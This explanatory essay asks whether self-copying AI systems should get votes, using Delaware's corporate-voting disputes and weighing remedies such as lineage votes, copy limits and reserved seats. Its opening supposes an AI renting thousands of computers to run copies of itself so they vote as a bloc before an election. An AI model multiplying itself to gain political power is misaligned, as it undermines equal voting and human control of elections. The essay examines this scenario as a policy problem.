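Friedman imagines an AI that rents ten thousand computers for two days each, just before election day, to run copies of itself. At a made-up price of £20 a day for each computer, this would cost £400,000. The copies would start with the same memories and values, so they would probably vote together at first. Human parents, as Wright points out, would have to wait 18 years for their children to vote, and the children might then vote for somebody else.

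This could happen even if the machine itself were not ambitious. The AI researcher Rachel Lomasky, writing in Cato Unbound, expects people to oppose a large new group of voters unless they think it will vote their way. Parties might then race each other to build machines that would vote for them. Szentgáli-Tóth has the same worry and thinks such a race would badly damage trust in democracy.

### How companies multiplied votes in Delaware

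About 40 towns and cities in Delaware already let some companies and other legal entities that own land vote in certain elections, according to research by the historian Dael Norwood reported in Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?* (2026). In Newark, the practice went back to a 1960s law meant to give out-of-town owners a say in elections on tax increases, as Associated Press' *Newark Could Consider Law Barring Some from Voting Twice* (2018) explains.

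People can create companies nearly as easily as they can copy programs. A Newark voter who transferred her house to a new limited liability company (LLC) could vote once as an individual and once on behalf of the company, according to *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019). In June 2018, one person who represented 31 LLCs, each with its own parcel of land, voted 31 times. This was legal under the city's charter at the time, according to Delaware Public Media's *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections*. Newark later stopped allowing companies to vote.

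The charter of Fenwick Island, a beach town with about 400 full-time residents, has let companies, trusts and partnerships that own property vote for the town council since 2008. In 2024 they cast 109 votes, or 23% of the total. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Delaware sued, arguing that this diluted human votes and violated the state constitution's guarantee of "free and equal" elections. A judge dismissed the case on 26 May 2026.

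Judge Karsnitz (2026) opens his opinion in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island* by asking what a person is. According to WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* (2026), he answered that Delaware's corporate law treats business entities as persons. He admitted that "even HAL controlling a small town", a reference to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a frightening idea, but held that the ACLU had not shown that the charter made elections unequal.

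Corporate law is a poor guide here, because it makes companies persons for business, not elections. The town's mayor, Natalie Magdeburger, gave the better argument that an owner who pays taxes and has to follow the town's ordinances should have a say in who represents it. Her argument rests on the owner's interests and on its having to obey the laws, not on any ability to choose. Most of the entities, she said, are family trusts that hold houses, and nobody supposes that a trust thinks about the candidates. But the interests in a family trust belong to the family, so they are a reason to consider giving a vote to its members rather than to the trust itself.

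The dispute over corporate voting in Delaware is unresolved. In June 2026, the state's legislature passed a constitutional amendment that would let only "natural persons" vote in local elections, but it must pass again in the next session (Delaware Public Media, *ACLU of Delaware's opening brief in case against Fenwick filed*, 2026). This would presumably exclude machines too. The state's Supreme Court paused the ACLU's appeal in November (Bouthier, *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting*, 2026).

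### What the remedies would cost

Fenwick Island lets each person vote only once, whether as a resident or for an entity, according to Spotlight Delaware (2025). Under that rule, the 31 votes in Newark would have been one. But the ACLU's lawyer says the charter does not limit how many entities connected with one property can vote, so ten cousins could apparently put a beach house into ten companies and each cast one company's vote.

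A similar rule would work for machines that somebody controls. If a party owned all 10,001 copies, officials could ignore the copies and count only the party's human members. But no person would control a machine that was independent enough to deserve a vote, so officials would have nobody to count in its place.

The town could give one vote to each lineage, meaning an original and everything copied from it, so the 10,001 copies would share a vote. This seems fair on the day of the copying, when they all want the same things. After twenty years, one copy might be a nurse in Leeds and another a miner in Chile, with no more in common than two sisters. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg, and each has a vote. A developer could also evade the rule by training 10,001 slightly different models and claiming a vote for each, unless officials could say how different a machine has to be to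 start a new lineage.

The lineage rule would be even harsher if people could be uploaded. Friedman considers the possibility that engineers could one day read the information in someone's brain and run it on a computer. If a 60-year-old voter had this done and her original body survived, she and the upload would have to share the vote she had held alone for 42 years.

A limit on copying would keep every vote equal, but it would restrict who may come into existence. Calo notes that American law treats having children as a basic civil right, and few people would accept a rule that took the vote away from citizens who had more than two children. The limit might be easier to justify for machines, since no human family can grow from one member to 16,384 in a day. But machine citizens would still lack a freedom that human citizens have.

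Making each copy wait 18 years to vote would formally treat machines and children alike. Wright doubts that the human voting age makes sense for robots, because a robot might be most competent soon after it is switched on and obsolete long before it turned 18. A shorter wait would suit such a machine better, but it would also make it easier for a political party to have copies made in time to vote in an election.

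The law could also require whoever creates a copy to support it for life, much as parents have to support a child until it grows up. Friedman asks whether an AI that shut down its extra copies after the election would have committed mass suicide or mass murder. If the copies are people, the law could forbid shutting them down. At £20 a day each, 10,001 copies would then cost about £73 million a year instead of £400,000 once. This remedy does the least damage to equality among voters, because every copy would have a full vote and nobody would have to limit the number of copies. But computing may become very cheap, and a rich party could afford far more voters than a poor one.

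Lomasky suggests that the most sophisticated machines might have votes that count for more, while those below some threshold would have a fraction of a vote. Weighting votes would not solve the problem of copying, since 10,001 copies of a sophisticated machine would have even more power than if each had one ordinary vote. It would also be hard to explain why the same principle should not give a professor more votes than a cleaner.

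A town could instead reserve a fixed share of its council for machines. Suppose 10,000 people elect nine members and the machines elect one, however many machines there are. The machines couldn't gain more seats by copying themselves, though one machine could still outvote the others that way. But with 10,001 machines, each person's vote would carry about nine times the weight of a machine's. If the machines had the same interests as people and lived under the same laws, they could fairly object, and the town's only good answer would be that it had found no safer way to let them vote at all.
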